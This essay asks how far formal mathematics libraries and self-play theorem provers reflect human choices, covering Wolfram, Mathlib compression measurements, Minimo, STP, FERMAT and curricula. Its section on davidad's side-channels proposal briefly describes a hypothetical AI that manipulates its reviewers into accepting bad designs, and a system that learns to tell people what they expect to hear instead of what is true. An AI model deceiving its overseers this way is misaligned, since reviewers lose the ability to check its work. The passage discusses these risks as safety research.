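Wolfram also asked how soon a searcher would find logic at all. In January 2000 he went through possible axioms for Nand, shortest first. Nothing with four uses of Nand or fewer could work. Fourteen candidates with five uses looked promising, and then all of them failed. Of the 288,684 candidates with six uses, 25 survived the first tests and two turned out to be enough for the whole of logic. One is

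$$((p\uparrow q)\uparrow r)\uparrow(p\uparrow((p\uparrow r)\uparrow p)) = r.$$

Wolfram estimated that someone who listed axiom systems from the simplest upwards would reach the one for logic at about the hundred-thousandth place. Minsky's counting machines were among the first few thousand machines. Although Wolfram found the best evidence for forced choices within logic, he concluded that people had invented logic more than they had discovered it. He wrote in *A New Kind of Science* that history seems to be the only thing that determines which axiom systems mathematicians use.

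The estimate is weaker evidence against Minsky than it seems, because it measures the length of an axiom in one notation, and no one came to logic by going through a list. People reason about whatever they study, so a system that describes valid reasoning would be useful to almost any makers, however far down the list it was. Wolfram rejected explanations of this sort because nothing obvious distinguishes the familiar axiom systems from the others he examined, but he has since moved some way towards the opposite view. His *The Physicalization of Metamathematics and Its Implications for the Foundations of Mathematics* argues that makers who have limited computing power and need their knowledge to be coherent can use only certain kinds of mathematics. It even suggests that they might have to accept the continuum hypothesis. That would make Hamkins's example of a contingent axiom a forced one,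 but Wolfram gives no proof.

### Why the rule stops working outside logic

Logic is a very small subject. Anyone can check a law with three letters by trying the eight combinations of true and false, and no theorem needs a proof longer than some known limit. In other subjects the rule soon fails. If a field has a finite list of axioms, the rule stops marking theorems once the marked ones imply all the axioms, because every later theorem follows from earlier ones. It would therefore leave out almost everything in a textbook on group theory. Wolfram recognized this himself, and compared it to the claim that once we know the rules of a system, nothing else about it is interesting.

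Wolfram's suggestion about long proofs does not solve the problem. He suspects that in fields such as arithmetic, many short theorems have only extremely long proofs. Those theorems would pass the amended test, but he expects that mathematicians would rarely care about them because they would look like isolated facts. In *Empirical metamathematics*, Wolfram (2002) therefore considers the links between theorems. He proposes that an interesting theorem is hard to deduce from earlier ones but well connected, and that a powerful one makes the proofs of many others much shorter. These definitions do not mention people, so in principle a program could apply them to a library without names.

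### Definitions inside definitions

A more recent version of this idea starts from the way we write numbers. A million takes a million strokes in tally marks but only seven digits in decimal notation. In *Compression is all you need*, Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues (2026) at Logical Intelligence, a company with its own theorem-proving system, argue that human mathematics as a whole works like decimal notation. People name something long, use the name in the next definition or theorem, name that, and continue. They believe that the mathematics people value is the small part of all possible mathematics in which naming things this way saves a great deal of writing.

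They measure three things. The wrapped length of an entry is its length as written, with names. The unwrapped length is its length after every name is replaced by its definition, until only basic symbols are left. The depth is the largest number of layers of definitions between the entry and those symbols. In the small example below, the lengths include the words and signs of logic and arithmetic but not the letters or numerals.

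| Definition | Depth | Wrapped | Unwrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| a divides b: for some c, a × c = b | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| p is prime: not p = 1, and for every d, if d divides p then d = 1 or d = p | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| p starts a twin pair: p is prime and p + 2 is prime | 3 | 4 | 24 |
| p starts a quadruplet: p starts a twin pair and p + 6 starts a twin pair | 4 | 4 | 50 |

The number 11 starts a quadruplet, because 11, 13, 17 and 19 are all prime. The last definition is no longer than the one before it, but it uses "twin pair" twice, so its unwrapped length is 24 + 24 + 2 = 50.

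Aksenov and colleagues compare mathematics with two models, each made of strings built from n basic symbols. In A_n only the number of each symbol matters, while in F_n the order matters too. With two symbols, there are 21 distinct strings of length 20 in A_2 and 1,048,576 in F_2.

Now allow abbreviations. In A_1, which has a single symbol, a string is just a whole number. Suppose we have abbreviations for 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each costs one token. With 27 tokens we can write every number up to 1,998 (999 already needs nine hundreds, nine tens and nine ones), and with 36 we can write every number up to 19,998. Each further nine tokens multiply the range by about ten. In general, if the abbreviations are powers of b, then s tokens reach a length proportional to

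$$b^{\,s/(n(b-1))}.$$

So a few abbreviations extend the range exponentially. In F_n they can't, because there are too many strings. Aksenov and colleagues prove that if the number of abbreviations of each length grows only like a power of that length, then s tokens cannot cover all strings longer than some fixed multiple of s. An exponentially large set of abbreviations would cover more, but would be too large for anyone to remember.

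### The measurements on Mathlib

Aksenov and colleagues then measured the October 17, 2025 version of Mathlib, which had 463,661 entries after they merged some circular ones. They included proofs as well as statements and treated Lean's built-in notions as the basic symbols.

- The median unwrapped length roughly doubles with each extra layer of depth. The deepest entries have about 300 layers, and the longest, a theorem in algebraic geometry, unwraps to about 10^104 basic symbols.
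- The median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens, however deep the entry is.
- The unwrapped length grows exponentially with the wrapped length, by about 0.4 bits per token, which means that it doubles every two and a half tokens. There are exceptions among the shortest entries, including an abbreviation of 7 tokens that unwraps to 10^48 symbols.

In A_n, powers of b would produce the first two patterns, and ordinary strings written with those powers would produce the third. Aksenov and colleagues find that the versions of F_n they considered fit badly, and they infer that human mathematics is a slowly growing region inside an exponentially growing space.

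The measurements are striking, but they don't support such a strong conclusion. Aksenov and colleagues reject F_n with few abbreviations because such abbreviations would almost never fit inside one another. That is true of abbreviations chosen at random, but not of ab, abab, abababab and so on in F_2, where each string is two copies of the one before. There is at most one abbreviation of any length, the wrapped length is always 2, and the unwrapped length doubles with every layer. This is much the same as the pattern in Mathlib, even though order matters throughout. The curves show that the people who wrote Mathlib built long things out of shorter ones, but a program that assembled meaningless definitions, each from two earlier ones, would produce similar curves.

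The study doesn't compare Mathlib with theorems that nobody selected. Contributors chose to include every entry in Mathlib, or software generated it from something they wrote, and people normally split up definitions that get too long. A fair test might take the implications between algebraic laws that Bolan and colleagues settled, or a random sample of provable statements, and use a program to find the definitions that shorten them most. If Mathlib still compressed far better, that would be good evidence for the thesis.

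There is some theoretical reason to expect mathematics to force most of the selection. The four conditions "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b" can't all be true, as one can check by trying the four combinations of true and false for a and b. With 300 letters there are about 2 × 10^90 combinations. For a typical impossible set of conditions of that size, mathematicians believe, but have not proved, that no proof is much shorter than trying them all. Each such impossibility is a theorem, and clever definitions would not make its proof short. Any makers with limited memory would have to leave most of these theorems out of their library, so the omission is close to forced.

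But definitions may also work well in many other regions, and people may have explored only one. Venkatesh agrees with Aksenov and colleagues that concepts compress long arguments, and he uses this to argue that mathematics is adapted to human psychology. They would disagree about whether makers with different memory and senses would find the same concepts. Agreement between human libraries can't settle this, because the people who wrote them learned much the same mathematics.

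When Aksenov and colleagues counted only definitions as abbreviations, leaving out lemmas and theorems, the definitions saved little space. They can't yet identify a set of abbreviations in Mathlib that plays the role of the powers of ten, and they call this a deep open problem.

They also propose compression as a measure of how interesting a theorem is. One score divides the unwrapped length by the wrapped length. Another divides the length of the proof by the length of the statement. Fermat's Last Theorem should score very high on the second, but so do some theorems that hardly anyone cares about. One example is the claim that a formal system has no proof of 0 = 1 with fewer than k symbols. Pavel Pudlák showed that in a sufficiently rich and consistent system, any proof of this claim has a length of at least roughly √k, whatever definitions one uses. A short phrase can define an extremely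 large k, so the score can be as high as one likes.

Aksenov and colleagues therefore suggest a method like PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, so that a theorem would also score highly if other high-scoring theorems depended on it. This is close to Wolfram's idea that interesting theorems are well connected. Aksenov and colleagues have not yet compared any of these scores with mathematicians' own judgements.

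## The view that training data can be kept free of facts about its makers

Venkatesh and Minsky were interested in the mathematics that people or aliens would produce if left to themselves. davidad takes up a more practical question in *Side-channels*, the 2022 post that contains the alternate-universe test, and argues that people could deliberately prepare training data that reveal nothing particular about them to a learner.

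A deterministic program is a mathematical function, so it gives the same output for the same input wherever it runs. Someone outside the computer can attach electrodes to its memory, but nothing inside the function can examine the outside in that way. If the same program runs on the same inputs in our universe and in the universe of the organosilicon octopuses, every step is identical, so no conclusion it reaches can depend on which universe it is in. It can learn about the outside only from its inputs, and inputs that pass the test don't help it do that. davidad concludes that a system built for a narrow task could be kept from learning any particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry. It might still infer that its makers have enough computing power to run it, though davidad is not sure even of that.

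Real computers have clocks, network connections and occasional memory errors, which engineers would have to shut out. If they can, keeping out facts about the makers depends only on the data. davidad's model case is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, without any human games. A simulator of Newtonian physics filled with randomly shaped objects would be more useful to engineers, but it is riskier because makers who live among solid objects are more likely to write one. Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, obviously contains facts about the people who made it.

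### Why keep a system ignorant of people

Kumar and Garrabrant want such a system mainly because its work would be easier to check. Their example in *Thoughts on Human Models* is an AI that designs a city's transport network, and that people first test on imaginary cities. Suppose half of its designs are good, and the reviewers accept every good design and one in ten of the bad ones. An accepted design is then good 10 times out of 11. But if the system knows the reviewers well enough to make every bad design look good, they accept every design, and only half of them are good.

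This reason is weaker for mathematics, because persuasion has no effect on the Lean kernel. But people still have to judge whether a formal statement means what its author intended, and they sometimes get it wrong. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal et al., 2026) describes a proving system that found a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, a proven theorem, because the formal version lacked a hypothesis.

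Kumar and Garrabrant also expect mistakes to do less harm. If a programmer gets the sign of the goal wrong, a system that tries to solve as few puzzles as possible is less alarming than one that tries to do what people like least. In 2019 a bug at OpenAI reversed the reward for a language model. Raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text.

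Hubinger's STEM AI turns the idea into a plan for training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* lists it sixth and assesses whether each proposed system would be safe and could compete with other kinds of AI. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves have doubts about competitiveness. They write that even if a system could prove any theorem, it is not obvious how people would get from there to a better future.

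### Leaks, human concepts and usefulness

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, worried that a system that answers people's questions might learn to predict what a person would say instead of saying what is true. One remedy is to hide information about people from the system, but Christiano doubts that this would work (*Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, 2021). Human artefacts show how people reason and which concepts they find natural, so some information will leak. A moderate leak might be harmless. But the remedy relies on hiding a fixed set of facts from a learner that keeps getting better at working things out, which Christiano compares to security through obscurity.

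If the data pass the test exactly, davidad has a good answer, because a cleverer learner gains nothing. But Christiano's worry applies in full to data that only nearly pass, and Mathlib is just the kind of artefact he has in mind. It is also hard to tell how close any data come to passing. As someone points out in the discussion under Christiano's post, nobody can repeat the training in worlds where people are different, so the probability that octopuses would have produced the same data is always a guess.

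Jan Kulveit, replying to Kumar and Garrabrant, argued that practically every concept we use is implicitly human. For example, someone designing a robot to avoid side effects has to decide which changes to a room count. A broken vase counts and a stirred-up air current does not, because people care about vases. Kulveit thought that only quantum field theory might be an exception, and was not certain even of that. Quantum field theory would fail davidad's test anyway, since it describes our physics and not the octopuses'. Pure mathematics has a better chance of meeting both standards, but its definitions also leave things out. The definition of a group leaves out everything about a set of symmetries except how they combine, and Venkatesh and Minsky would disagree about whether aliens would leave out the same things.

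A bigger problem is that this restriction would make a system less useful. To design a faster processor, a system has to know what existing factories can do, which materials are available and what customers want. The octopuses' universe has different atoms and therefore a different chemical industry. Nearly everything an engineer needs to know would fail the test, except a few narrow problems that someone has separated from their origins. davidad acknowledges this trade-off. Formal mathematics is one of the few subjects in which problems separated from their origins are still worth solving.

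### How much the rules of Go reveal

Strictly speaking, even Go fails the test, because the octopuses might never have invented it. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and capture each other's stones by surrounding them. A learner might guess from these rules that the game's makers enjoy contests and are used to flat surfaces.

How much the learner could find out is limited, because a choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits of information on average, about the makers and everything else combined. If the makers could have picked any of 32 board sizes, the learner can get at most 5 bits from the size. The millions of games AlphaZero can play add nothing about the makers, because the rules, the learning program and the starting value of its random-number generator determine every move. No learner could work out the genome of the virus that causes COVID-19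 from the rules of a board game, because the genome has about 30,000 letters of four kinds, or about 60,000 bits.

Small choices can still be strong evidence when combined. The discussion under davidad's post turned to how computers store numbers, and davidad expected at least 10% of alien computers to share one detail of our format, a special treatment of very small numbers. A critic answered that each such detail still reveals "another few bits". If all human computers and 10% of alien ones have this detail, then seeing it favours humans by 10 to 1, or 3.3 bits. Five independent details like that would favour humans by 100,000 to 1. So a few arbitrary choices could distinguish us from the octopuses, but only for a learner that already had a description of both. Without those descriptions, the learner would know only that its makers store numbers in a certain way.

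### Minimo: starting from the axioms

Unlike Go, which has a fixed starting position and a rule for who wins, mathematics has no rule for which statement to try next, so a system that learns it by self-play must set its own problems. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, called Minimo. It uses a small language model whose parameters, about 8.5 million of them, start at random values, so the model has never seen human text. Training repeats four steps.

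1. The model writes 200 conjectures. A filter blocks any character that could not be part of a grammatical statement, so even the random model writes valid ones.
2. The system searches for a proof of each conjecture.
3. It sorts the proofs it finds by how probable the model considered them. The least probable 10% count as hard.
4. The model trains on the proofs, and also learns to write conjectures that are hard but provable.

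At first the system proves only 10 to 20% of its conjectures, but it can learn from the failures too. A search for a proof of 2 + 1 = 0 will fail, but it may find a proof of 2 + 1 = 3, which becomes a training example. Without training on these proofs, the conjectures soon became easy and stayed easy.

Over the five rounds, the average proof in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5, and the longest from 4 to 9. Minimo also improved on theorems it had not trained on, from a logic textbook by Stephen Kleene and from the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to use Lean. Its own theorems were dull. One of the last conjectures in group theory was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then

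$$e^2 = e(e(e((g^{-1})^2))).$$

Here e is the element that behaves like 1, so both sides equal e. Minimo cannot name a new concept or reuse a theorem it has proved, so it can make a conjecture harder mainly by making it longer.

People made many of the choices before training began. Poesia and colleagues picked three subjects (logic, arithmetic and groups) and wrote the axioms. Their logic includes the law of excluded middle, which some mathematicians reject. Their groups all satisfy ab = ba, which rules out the rotations of a cube. They marked many axioms to show whether the search should work forwards from known facts or backwards from the goal, and they decided that a good problem is a hard one that the system can still solve. They also left a few explicit traces in the axioms, which use English words such as "false" and "and" even though the model reads one character at a time and arbitrary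 labels would work just as well.

### STP: starting from Mathlib

In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) also used self-play, but they began with a language model that could already write Lean proofs. They taught it to make conjectures using theorems from libraries such as Mathlib. Given one theorem and a lemma from its proof, the model had to write a later theorem from the same file whose proof used the same lemma. It was therefore directly learning what people chose to state next, which is a selection trace.

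The self-play itself also starts from human statements, mostly the 89,000 or so in a collection called LeanWorkbook. The model proposes variations on those it has proved, and tries to prove both the variations and the statements that are left. It then trains on the best of its own conjectures, which have to meet several conditions:

- The model must be able to prove the conjecture, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts.
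- The proof must use the lemma that the model started from.
- The proof must not be too short for the length of the statement. This is the ratio that Aksenov and colleagues proposed as a measure of interest, and it would probably have removed the conjecture about e.

Finally, the program gives more weight to conjectures that resemble the human statements it has not yet proved. Dong and Ma added this because the model might otherwise keep producing the same kind of problem. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures still tend to cluster around a few topics.

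The method worked well for its time. After 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million attempted proofs, STP had proved 28.5% of LeanWorkbook. The best earlier system, which trained only on the human statements, had reached 13.2%. At one point in a separate experiment, only 131 of 2.5 million attempts at the remaining human statements succeeded, which left little to train on, but the model could prove at least 47% of its own conjectures. Self-play solved the shortage of suitable exercises, but people still determined what those exercises were like.

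*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats two theorems as neighbours if every prover of a certain type succeeds on them about equally often. A system that makes conjectures can move from neighbour to neighbour, and which theorems it can reach depends on its starting point and on the provers. In STP, both came from human mathematics.

### FERMAT: inventing concepts

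Neither Minimo nor STP builds up definitions of its own. Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation*, made that the main task. Their environment, FERMAT, has nine rules for making new concepts from old ones and four for making conjectures. It could get from multiplication to prime numbers like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Start with multiplication | x × z = y |
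| Require only that some z exists | x divides y |
| Count the possible values of x | the number of divisors of y |
| Require the count to be 2 | y is prime |

Most sequences of rules produce nothing interesting, so the program needs a score to choose which concepts to develop. A second program, EvoAbstract, searches for a good one. The language model GPT-4o-mini writes possible scores as short pieces of code, FERMAT tests them, and GPT-4o-mini writes new versions of the most successful ones. It also occasionally picks out useful fragments for later versions to reuse.

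A score is successful if it leads FERMAT to rediscover many of the 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems that Tsoukalas and colleagues took from a number theory textbook. The book is a set of 104 problems from the training of the US team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Starting from basic arithmetic, FERMAT found this many on average:

| How FERMAT chose what to develop | Items found, out of 180 |
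|---|---|
| At random | 4.44 |
| Concepts with the fewest construction steps first | 8.55 |
| Best score from EvoAbstract, without shared fragments | 22.41 |
| Best score from EvoAbstract | 23.98 |

The shared fragments probably made no real difference, because the results varied widely between runs and the simpler search did better from the two other starting points. In the second row, preferring simple concepts nearly doubled the number of textbook ideas that FERMAT found, even though it requires no knowledge of the textbook. This somewhat supports Minsky's view that different searchers find the same simple things. But people wrote the nine rules, following an older program called HR, and the rules make it easy to reach ideas like divisibility.

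Of these systems, EvoAbstract has the goal that most openly reflects human choices. Tsoukalas and colleagues reward it for reproducing part of the canon, the results that people teach and list as landmarks. A learner that saw only which outputs scored well could infer something about what Olympiad coaches teach.

### Three axioms and one rule

*Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (Ota, Osa and Harada, 2026) describes a more recent system, the one that comes closest to davidad's ideal. An untrained network starts with three axioms of logic and a single rule, modus ponens, which derives Y from X and X → Y (the arrow means "implies"). The first axiom is A → (B → A), and the second is (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C)). The network has only four moves. It can write down any of the three axioms or apply the rule. Proving A → A takes five moves.

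| Move | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Axiom 1 | A → (A → A) |
| 2. Axiom 1 | A → ((A → A) → A) |
| 3. Axiom 2 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) |
| 4. Rule, on lines 2 and 3 | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) |
| 5. Rule, on lines 1 and 4 | A → A |

In each attempt, the network makes up to seven moves toward a theorem it has found before. Any theorem it reaches on the way becomes a training example and a future goal, even if it doesn't reach its original goal. After a long series of attempts, the program selects theorems that are not special cases of others and that the network can't reliably prove again. Each of these becomes an extra move, and a new network starts from scratch. After six generations, the system had found tens of thousands of theorems and kept 38 as lemmas.

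Ota and colleagues tested it on 30 problems from Kleene's textbook, and it proved 30% of them. GPT-5 solved about 23% under the same rules, and did better when it could use the 38 lemmas.

Ota and colleagues print five of the lemmas. Two are also in Kleene's list: ¬A → (A → B), which says that anything follows from a contradiction, and (A → B) → ((C → A) → (C → B)). Another is easier to read with abbreviations. Write the second axiom as P → Q, where P is everything before its main arrow and Q is everything after it. The lemma is then

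$$(P\to(Q\to D))\to(P\to D).$$

It holds because Q already follows from P, but no textbook is likely to name it. The two matches are slight evidence that some choices are forced. They would be stronger evidence if the five lemmas were a random sample, but these five are the ones GPT-5 used to solve three example problems.

People still chose the axioms. Wolfram's single axiom for Nand would have produced the same logic, but different theorems would have been within seven moves of it. People also decided what makes a lemma useful, and no one has found a way to derive that decision from the mathematics alone. In *Usefulness-Driven Learning of Formal Mathematics*, Kasriel, Lu and colleagues (2025) added a test to Minimo's training that favours theorems that later proofs reuse and that make those proofs easier to find. In *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026),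 one agent earns a reward for statements that are provable enough, plus a small bonus for longer ones, while another tries to stop it by choosing which data it sees. These rules are all reasonable, but each reflects somebody's idea of good mathematics. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes how to reward new abstractions as an open problem.

### Which of these systems pass

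| System | What people supplied at the start | What people chose to reward or keep | Language model trained on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Axioms for three subjects, search hints | Hard but provable conjectures | None |
| STP | Library proofs, about 89,000 statements | Hard conjectures that resemble human ones | Makes the conjectures and proves them |
| FERMAT with EvoAbstract | A few concepts, 13 rules | Rediscovery of textbook items | Writes the scores |
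| Ota and colleagues | Three axioms, one rule | General theorems that are hard to prove again | None during the search |

STP clearly fails the alternate-universe test, because the octopuses would not have written the same 89,000 exercises. Any system that starts from Mathlib or from a model trained on human text would also fail.

By a strict standard, the systems that start from axioms also fail to keep their data free of facts about their makers, but only just. The three axioms that Ota and colleagues used take 29 symbols from an alphabet of five, when written with arrows, letters and a sign for "false". There are 5²⁹ strings of that length, so the axioms contain at most 68 bits of information, and much less about the makers if any logician would have chosen similar axioms. As with Go, the tens of thousands of theorems add no information, because the axioms, the program and its random numbers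 determine them all.

The training program also contains a little information about its makers. If a learner could inspect its own training, it would find sizes such as 128, 512 and 8,192, which are powers of two, as well as a learning rate of 0.001 and another setting of 0.1. It might conclude that its makers use binary computers and count in tens. The network of Ota and colleagues receives only formulas, so it has no direct access to these numbers, and anyone preparing a system for davidad's purpose could replace them.

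Information about the makers can also enter through selection, which is easier to overlook. If researchers try many versions of a system and keep the one that does best on Kleene's problems, their choice carries information about Kleene. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this sort of selection pressure and expect it to be weak. They are probably right, since choosing the best of 1,000 versions adds only about 10 bits.

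So davidad is approximately right about systems that start from a few axioms, but these systems can't yet do much mathematics. The one built by Ota and colleagues has proofs for nine textbook exercises in elementary logic. In the same year, Moalla and colleagues used GPT-5.5, a general model trained on human text, to solve 670 of 672 problems from the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate competition. STP had solved 8 of 644. AlphaZero showed that a program can master Go without human examples, but nobody has yet got from bare axioms to research mathematics in the same way.

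## How libraries and curricula were chosen and ordered

A system that starts from Mathlib inherits choices that people made before it existed, and the record of who made them is unusually good for formal libraries. One of the most influential choices began as an amusement for the millennium. In July 1999, when film institutes and publishers were announcing the 100 best films and books, Paul and Jack Abad presented a list of 100 theorems at a mathematics conference. *The Hundred Greatest Theorems*, a web page with the list, gives their three criteria: a theorem's place in the literature, the quality of its proof and how unexpected the result was. Unlike Wolfram's rule for logic, which depends only on which theorems follow from which, these criteria all depend on readers, including what they expected to be true.

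Freek Wiedijk, a Dutch computer scientist, spread the list among people who use proof assistants. In a message headed *List*, he offered it to users of the proof assistant Mizar "in case someone wants to write another Mizar article". His web page *Formalizing 100 Theorems* records which of the theorems have been proved in each proof assistant. Wiedijk calls the list "rather arbitrary" and most of its theorems elementary, but he ranks the proof assistants by how many of them each has proved. David A. Wheeler, on a page that tracks Metamath's score, writes that people use the list, "rightly or wrongly", to judge proof systems.

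Mizar's users keep their own tally, which stood at 71 in June 2025. ACL2's users also keep one, although according to ACL2's page on the list, they have mostly proved very different things, such as the correctness of hardware designs. Their 2023 slides, also called *Formalizing 100 Theorems*, give a total of 44 theorems: 20 in number theory, 12 in analysis, 8 in combinatorics, 3 in group theory and 1 in logic.

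More than a dozen proof assistants now have proofs of theorems from the list. This agreement is poor evidence that mathematics forces the selection, because everyone was working from the same list. Some of its entries also reflect human conventions. One is the rule that 3 divides a number exactly when 3 divides the sum of its digits, which holds in base ten but not in base eight. Another is the birthday problem, which people usually state for a year of 365 days.

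Wiedijk also lists 41 theorems that people have complained are missing, including Stokes' theorem, the fundamental theorem of Galois theory and the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options. Knill's *Some Fundamental Theorems in Mathematics* offers an alternative list of 272 theorems, chosen for being elegant to state, beautiful or useful, and admits that any such list is a matter of taste. Reid Barton, a Lean user, preferred a list of this kind: "This is what I wish the 100 theorems list looked like" (Barton (2020), in *lots of theorems*).

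### A French exam and an English degree

The contributors to Mathlib also wanted to know how much of an undergraduate degree the library covered, so they needed a list of what undergraduates learn. In *Undergraduate math list*, Massot (2020) proposed the syllabus of the agrégation, the French national exam for future high school teachers, explaining that "the convenient data set I was able to find happens to be in French". Johan Commelin, another contributor, suggested that volunteers translate the whole syllabus before adding any links to Mathlib, to prevent cheating. He presumably meant bending the list towards what the library already had.

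The checklist does follow the French syllabus, as the Lean community's *Missing undergraduate mathematics in mathlib* states at the top. It also has at least one item that puzzles people from elsewhere. When a newcomer offered to formalize the "kernels lemma" (Moulin (2026), in *New Member*), an experienced user had never heard of it, and then realised that it was there because French courses teach it. Take a linear map f and two polynomials P and Q with no common factor. Then

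$$\ker\,(PQ)(f) = \ker P(f)\oplus\ker Q(f),$$

where ker means the set of things that a map sends to zero. For example, let f turn a function g(x) into g(−x). Doing this twice changes nothing, so f² − 1, which is (f − 1)(f + 1), sends every function to zero. The lemma then says that every function is the sum of one that f leaves alone and one whose sign f reverses, in exactly one way. These are its even and odd parts.

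Anyone who studies linear maps, in France or elsewhere, will meet cases like this. The decision to treat the fact as a separate result that every student should know was less inevitable. If someone adds the lemma to Mathlib because it is on the checklist, the library's contents will partly reflect a French exam, although a learner that had never heard of France could not identify that source.

The list of topics still missing from the library has more than 30 entries under numerical analysis, including Newton's method and the fast Fourier transform, but only three under rings and fields. These numbers are rough because some topics appeared on both this list and the list of what the library has, as Raghuram (2025) noticed in *Conflicting info on website about undergrad maths in mathlib*. But the difference is large, and it fits Venkatesh's observation that pure mathematicians tend not to know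 the methods of people who design calculations.

Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, started with the mathematics in his own university's degree. His Xena Project encourages undergraduates to use Lean, and one of its goals was to formalize the main results of all Imperial's pure mathematics courses. According to the project's code page, Buzzard at first imagined a separate collection of files, but Mathlib took over that role.

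He and his students began with the material he was teaching to first-years. Buzzard, in *Formalising Undergraduate Mathematics*, recalls that equivalence relations were a joy to formalize, while sine and cosine were essentially impossible at the time. An equivalence relation needs almost nothing except the idea of a relation. At school, sine is a ratio of two sides of a triangle, but a proof assistant also needs to know what an angle is, and measuring one means measuring the length of a curve. It is easier to define sine by the infinite series

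$$\sin x = x - \frac{x^3}{6} + \frac{x^5}{120} - \cdots,$$

but then somebody must first formalize limits. Buzzard concluded that one should not formalize mathematics in the order that undergraduates learn it.

The physicist and mathematician Yang-Hui He (2026), in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, writes that the students finished the standard curriculum in 2023. This was not true by the French standard, at least, since the kernels lemma was still missing in 2026. His other examples show how far the library departed from the order in which a degree teaches mathematics. In 2019 Buzzard, Commelin and Massot formalized perfectoid spaces, a recent research topic for which Peter Scholze had won a Fields Medal. Buzzard calls this a marketing strategy, and it did attract mainstream mathematicians to Lean. In January 2026 Mathlib still had no definition of the Bessel function, which physicists have used since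 the 19th century for problems such as the vibration of a drum. Yang-Hui He writes that it was missing only because nobody had been there to type it in.

### What other communities built

Libraries differ between communities, as we would expect if the people in them chose differently. The sizes below come from Baanen and colleagues, who compared Mathlib with three other collections in 2025.

| Library | Lines of code | A typical interest |
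|---|---|---|
| Mizar Mathematical Library | 3.7 million | Ordered sets |
| Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs | 4.8 million | Algorithms |
| Mathematical Components, for Rocq | 150,000 | Finite groups |
| Mathlib, for Lean | 1.9 million | Current research in pure mathematics |

Mizar's users spent years on a single textbook about continuous lattices, a kind of ordered set useful in the theory of programming languages. About half the articles in Isabelle's archive verify or analyse algorithms, so Baanen and colleagues consider Mizar's library the larger collection of mathematics, although Mizar's has fewer lines. Researchers used Rocq (formerly Coq) to formalize the Feit–Thompson theorem, which says that any finite group with an odd number of elements can be built from commutative ones. That proof is about as long as the whole Mathematical Components library.

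The largest project in HOL Light was the proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the way grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that twelve referees worked on it for four years and would say only that they were 99% sure. Hales decided that a machine had to check it, and the project, called Flyspeck, lasted from 2003 to 2014. If the referees had been satisfied, he would have had much less reason to start. Flyspeck did not raise HOL Light's score on Wiedijk's page, nor did the Feit–Thompson theorem raise Rocq's, because neither theorem was on the Abads' list.

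Some of these differences come from the programs, not from people's tastes. Baanen and colleagues note that Rocq's logical foundations make it easier to express elaborate objects, while Isabelle has very powerful automation. The communities have also influenced one another. *The ALEXANDRIA Project* (Paulson 2023), a history of a Cambridge project to formalize mathematics in Isabelle, discusses Buzzard's Lean project at the point where Paulson's group turned to more advanced mathematics. So the libraries are not independent samples, even of human choices. They do show that communities with different jobs filled their libraries with different things, as Venkatesh's example from linear algebra would suggest.

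### A sequence that belonged elsewhere

Walter Moreira and Joe Stubbs, of the University of Texas at Austin, wanted Mathlib to include some results on Sylvester's sequence, from an exercise in a textbook. The sequence starts with 2, and each later term is the product of all the earlier ones, plus 1:

$$2,\quad 3,\quad 7,\quad 43,\quad 1807,\ \dots$$

The reciprocals of the terms add up to 1, and the first four add up to 1 − 1/1806. No two terms share a prime factor, because dividing a term by any factor of an earlier one leaves remainder 1. Each term therefore has at least one new prime factor, which gives another proof that there are infinitely many primes. For instance, the term 1807 is 13 × 139.

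Moreira and Stubbs (2026), in *Sequencelib*, report that after a discussion with some of Mathlib's main maintainers, "it was decided" that the results were not appropriate for Mathlib and would fit better in a separate library. They don't record the reasons, but they say their own library welcomes results that are not in the most general or abstract form, which suggests that the results were not general or abstract enough for Mathlib. The maintainers seem to have been deciding what sort of library Mathlib should be, rather than objecting to the truth or difficulty of the results.

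Sequencelib formalizes sequences from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which Neil Sloane started in 1964 and which now has more than 390,000 sequences. Moreira and Stubbs used an automatic translation program to formalize over 25,000 of them and prove more than 1.6 million theorems about their values. That is over five times as many theorems as Mathlib has, but a typical one only gives the value of a single term in a sequence. If Mathlib's maintainers had accepted all of them, a learner that inferred people's interests from theorem counts would have wrongly concluded that Mathlib's makers cared mostly about integer sequences.

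### How much freedom the order leaves

People also choose when to add each thing, although logic restricts them. Consider four theories: limits, derivatives, integrals and the fundamental theorem of calculus, which says that integration and differentiation undo each other. In the usual development, derivatives and integrals both need limits, and the fundamental theorem needs all three. There are 4! = 24 ways to arrange four theories, but only two of them respect these dependencies:

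- limits, derivatives, integrals, fundamental theorem
- limits, integrals, derivatives, fundamental theorem

The base-2 logarithm of the number of permitted orders measures the remaining freedom in bits. Without dependencies, all 24 orders would be permitted, giving log₂ 24, or about 4.58 bits. The logical dependencies permit only 2 orders, so they reduce the freedom by about 3.58 bits, to 1 bit.

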